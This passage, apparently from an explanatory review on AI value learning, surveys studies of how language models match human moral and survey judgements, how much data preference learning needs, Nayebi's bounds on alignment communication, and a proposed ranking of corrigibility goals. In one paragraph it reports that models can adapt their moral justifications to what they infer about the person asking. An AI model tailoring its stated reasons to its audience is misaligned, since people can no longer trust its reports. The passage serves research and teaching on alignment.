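Researchers have also trained models specifically to learn human values. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Delphi, which was trained on 1.75 million human moral judgements, most of them made by educated crowd workers in the United States. Delphi handled small changes of context better than earlier models did, but the source of its data limits whose morality it learned.

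Language models' answers can correlate highly with human judgements and still differ from them in important ways. The Moral Machine study asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Larger language models broadly match people's overall preferences, but they give almost the same answer every time when people are divided. Their answers also match human judgements well in some languages and poorly in others.

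*Beyond Averages* (2026) finds a similar pattern in simulated consumer surveys. Language models reproduced the average effects of different conditions reasonably well, but they did not reproduce how much people differed, especially in how many items they would buy. Prompting the models to reason explicitly made the match worse.

Recent models can also get the public's average answers wrong. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), GPT-6-sol played a range of simulated citizens and answered survey questions on the environment and low birth rates. On seven questions, its answers differed from the public's by about 30 percentage points on average, whether it saw the original format or a simpler choice between two positions. Dedicated housing supply was among the top two choices of 98.8% of the simulated citizens, compared with 33.7% of real respondents.

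*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) asked people and five language models to judge whistleblowers. The models' moral judgements broadly matched people's, but the models judged the whistleblowers to be more concerned for others and less hostile than people did. In four of the five models, seeing a whistleblower as competitive was also less closely tied to judgements of character than it was in people. A machine can therefore agree with people about who acted well while disagreeing about their motives. This matters for learning values because an observer needs to know people's motives to separate what they want from their mistakes.

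These studies test whether models agree with people, who also disagree with each other. But they suggest that language models have learned many of the normative assumptions people share, enough to recognise a joke, a slip or a regret in ordinary cases. The models are less reliable where people are divided or the answer depends on culture.

### Predicting values and acting on them

A machine could predict human values accurately without serving them, just as a fraudster can know what a victim wants and still cheat them. Researchers can ask a language model what most people would say about an act, ask it whether the act is wrong, or give it a task in which it could commit the act. Success on one of these tests does not guarantee success on the others.

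Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, measured models' own moral judgements with a questionnaire based on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's theory of basic moral concerns. The models' answers differed from those of a representative sample of people, and the differences grew as the models became more capable. Kirgis did not test how well models predict what people would say, and more capable models may still be better at that. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* cites two further gaps. Models can endorse a principle in the abstract but judge concrete cases differently, and they can adapt their moral justifications to what they infer about the person asking.

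To get a language model to act on what it has learned about human values, developers have to train it further, often with human comparisons. Those comparisons bring back the near-rational model and its problems with raters' habits. But if the language model has already learned that people tend to overrate long or flattering answers, that information could help correct for this, though training may not use it.

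### How much data it takes

A learner also needs enough data, even if everyone agrees on how wants lead to choices. Suppose Dana picks her favourite of two meals 73% of the time. After eleven choices, there is a 95% chance that the meal she picked more often is her favourite. If she picks it only 52% of the time, reaching 95% takes about 1,700 choices. But the preferences that are hardest to detect usually matter least to her.

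Prior knowledge can greatly reduce the data needed to learn a person's preferences. There are about 9 × 10<sup>157</sup> ways to rank a hundred meals, so even if Dana always answered consistently, an observer might need at least 525 comparisons to find her ranking. If the observer knows that she scores each meal by a weighted sum of five known traits, such as sweetness and price, then at most about 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> rankings are possible, and 46 yes-or-no answers contain enough information to tell them apart. A language model can supply this kind of knowledge because people have written so much about what they like in food.

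More data of the same kind cannot fill every gap. If all the canteen's meals are equally salty, comparing them will never show how much Dana minds salt. *Probable but Not Valid* cites a study that trained a language model on a long-running American social survey. The model predicted people's missing answers well but did less well on questions that had never been in the survey. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) similarly reports that earlier language models matched human moral judgements when they had enough training data, but often did poorly on texts from a different field. These problems involve unseen cases, as the averaging theorems do, and the right new data can solve them. For example, a few saltier meals would show how much Dana minds salt.

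In some new situations, a person may not yet have a view for an AI to learn. Vinding (2018) argues in *Is AI Alignment Possible?* that no brain contains enough information to settle every moral dilemma that will arise. We can guess what a person would say about a future dilemma, but a little extra knowledge or experience could change the answer. Observing the person more closely would not reveal a view they had not formed. The AI would have to wait for them to form one, and the way it presented the dilemma could influence that view.

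These difficulties differ from the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. If raters mistake length for quality, a million more ratings will only reinforce that error in a reward model.

### The cost of agreeing on many values

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) draws another no free lunch conclusion, about how much people and machines have to communicate. In his model, *N* agents, some human and some artificial, exchange messages about *M* values, such as honesty or privacy. Each value assigns a score from 0 to 1 to every possible situation. The agents start with different beliefs about which situation they are in and must talk until, with high probability, their expected scores for each value differ by at most ε.

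Nayebi proves that in the worst case, the number of bits they must exchange grows at least in proportion to

*M* × *N*<sup>2</sup> × log(1/ε)

This holds even if all the agents are perfectly rational, honest and have unlimited computing power. Ten times as many values require ten times as many bits, and ten times as many agents require a hundred times as many. Greater precision adds far fewer bits, since tightening ε from 1% to 0.1% increases the number required by only half. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable and that people will have to agree on a short list.

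The formula alone does not support such a strong conclusion. For one person, one AI, a million values and a precision of 1%, it gives about 27 million bits, roughly the size of a photograph. The true figure depends on a constant the formula leaves out, but growth in proportion to the number of values is not a problem in itself. There are too many bits to send only if the list of values is astronomically long. For example, a hundred yes-or-no facts can describe about 10<sup>30</sup> situations, and a separate value for each situation would require more bits than anyone could ever send.

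Human values seem to be related to one another. Someone who objects to cruelty to dogs will probably object to cruelty to cats, so an AI that learns about one also learns about the other. Nayebi's bound is for the worst case, and relationships like this can greatly reduce the resources alignment actually takes. Nayebi (2025), an earlier version of the paper, also discusses conditions that make alignment more feasible, including ways to keep the number of tasks from exploding.

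The analysis also assumes that we can already separate what an agent wants from the mistakes it makes, because every agent can report how well it expects a situation to satisfy each value. It is closest to the textbook theorem that every learner does badly on some task, since it guarantees that a hard case exists without showing how often such cases arise.

A second result, more worrying in practice, is that agents with limited computing power that learn by sampling situations are likely to miss rare disasters. If one situation in a million is disastrous, a million random tests have a 37% chance of missing it, and three million still have a 5% chance. Nayebi therefore recommends deliberately testing the most dangerous kinds of situation instead of trying to cover everything evenly, and choosing those situations also takes prior knowledge.

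Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a related trade-off in training on human feedback. They argue that no system trained this way can simultaneously represent diverse human values closely, keep its data and computing needs manageable, and stay reliable under attack or in changed conditions.

One response is to ask an AI to learn less. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, Nayebi's post about his work, proposes five goals in strict order of priority: defer to people, preserve the off switch, tell the truth, avoid large side effects and, last, do the task. People who disagree about ethics might still accept such a list. A commenter objected that an AI with strictly ranked goals would in practice attend only to the first, since it could almost always slightly raise its chance of achieving that goal. Nayebi replied that the first four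 are simple checks on the next step, not aims to pursue into the distant future. The commenter accepted this but thought it would be hard to build an AI that worked that way. Nayebi suggests that the score for the task could come from human ratings. The ambiguity about wants and mistakes would then remain in that score, but the other four goals would provide protection.

### Copying people instead

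A machine can avoid having to separate planner from reward function by imitating what people do. Theorem 1 is then no obstacle, because the machine needs only the policy. Much of a language model's initial training is imitation of this kind, since the model learns to predict text that people wrote.

Imitation is enough when people already do a task well, but a perfect copy of Dana would eat cake every day even if she wanted to stop. Armstrong and Mindermann list three reasons to learn a reward function instead: a machine may need to outperform people, work in new environments, or have goals that people can inspect. If Dana's canteen closes, someone who knows that she wants something sweet can look for it elsewhere, which they couldn't do if they had only memorised "take the cake from the left-hand counter".

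Small errors can also add up over a long task. A learner that departs from its teacher's behaviour in 1% of steps has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a departure. Once it departs, it may face situations in which it has never seen the teacher act.

Developers can reduce copied mistakes by choosing better examples, such as a dietitian's menus instead of Dana's lunches. But choosing the menus for this reason requires the normative assumption that Dana's lunches are a mistake.
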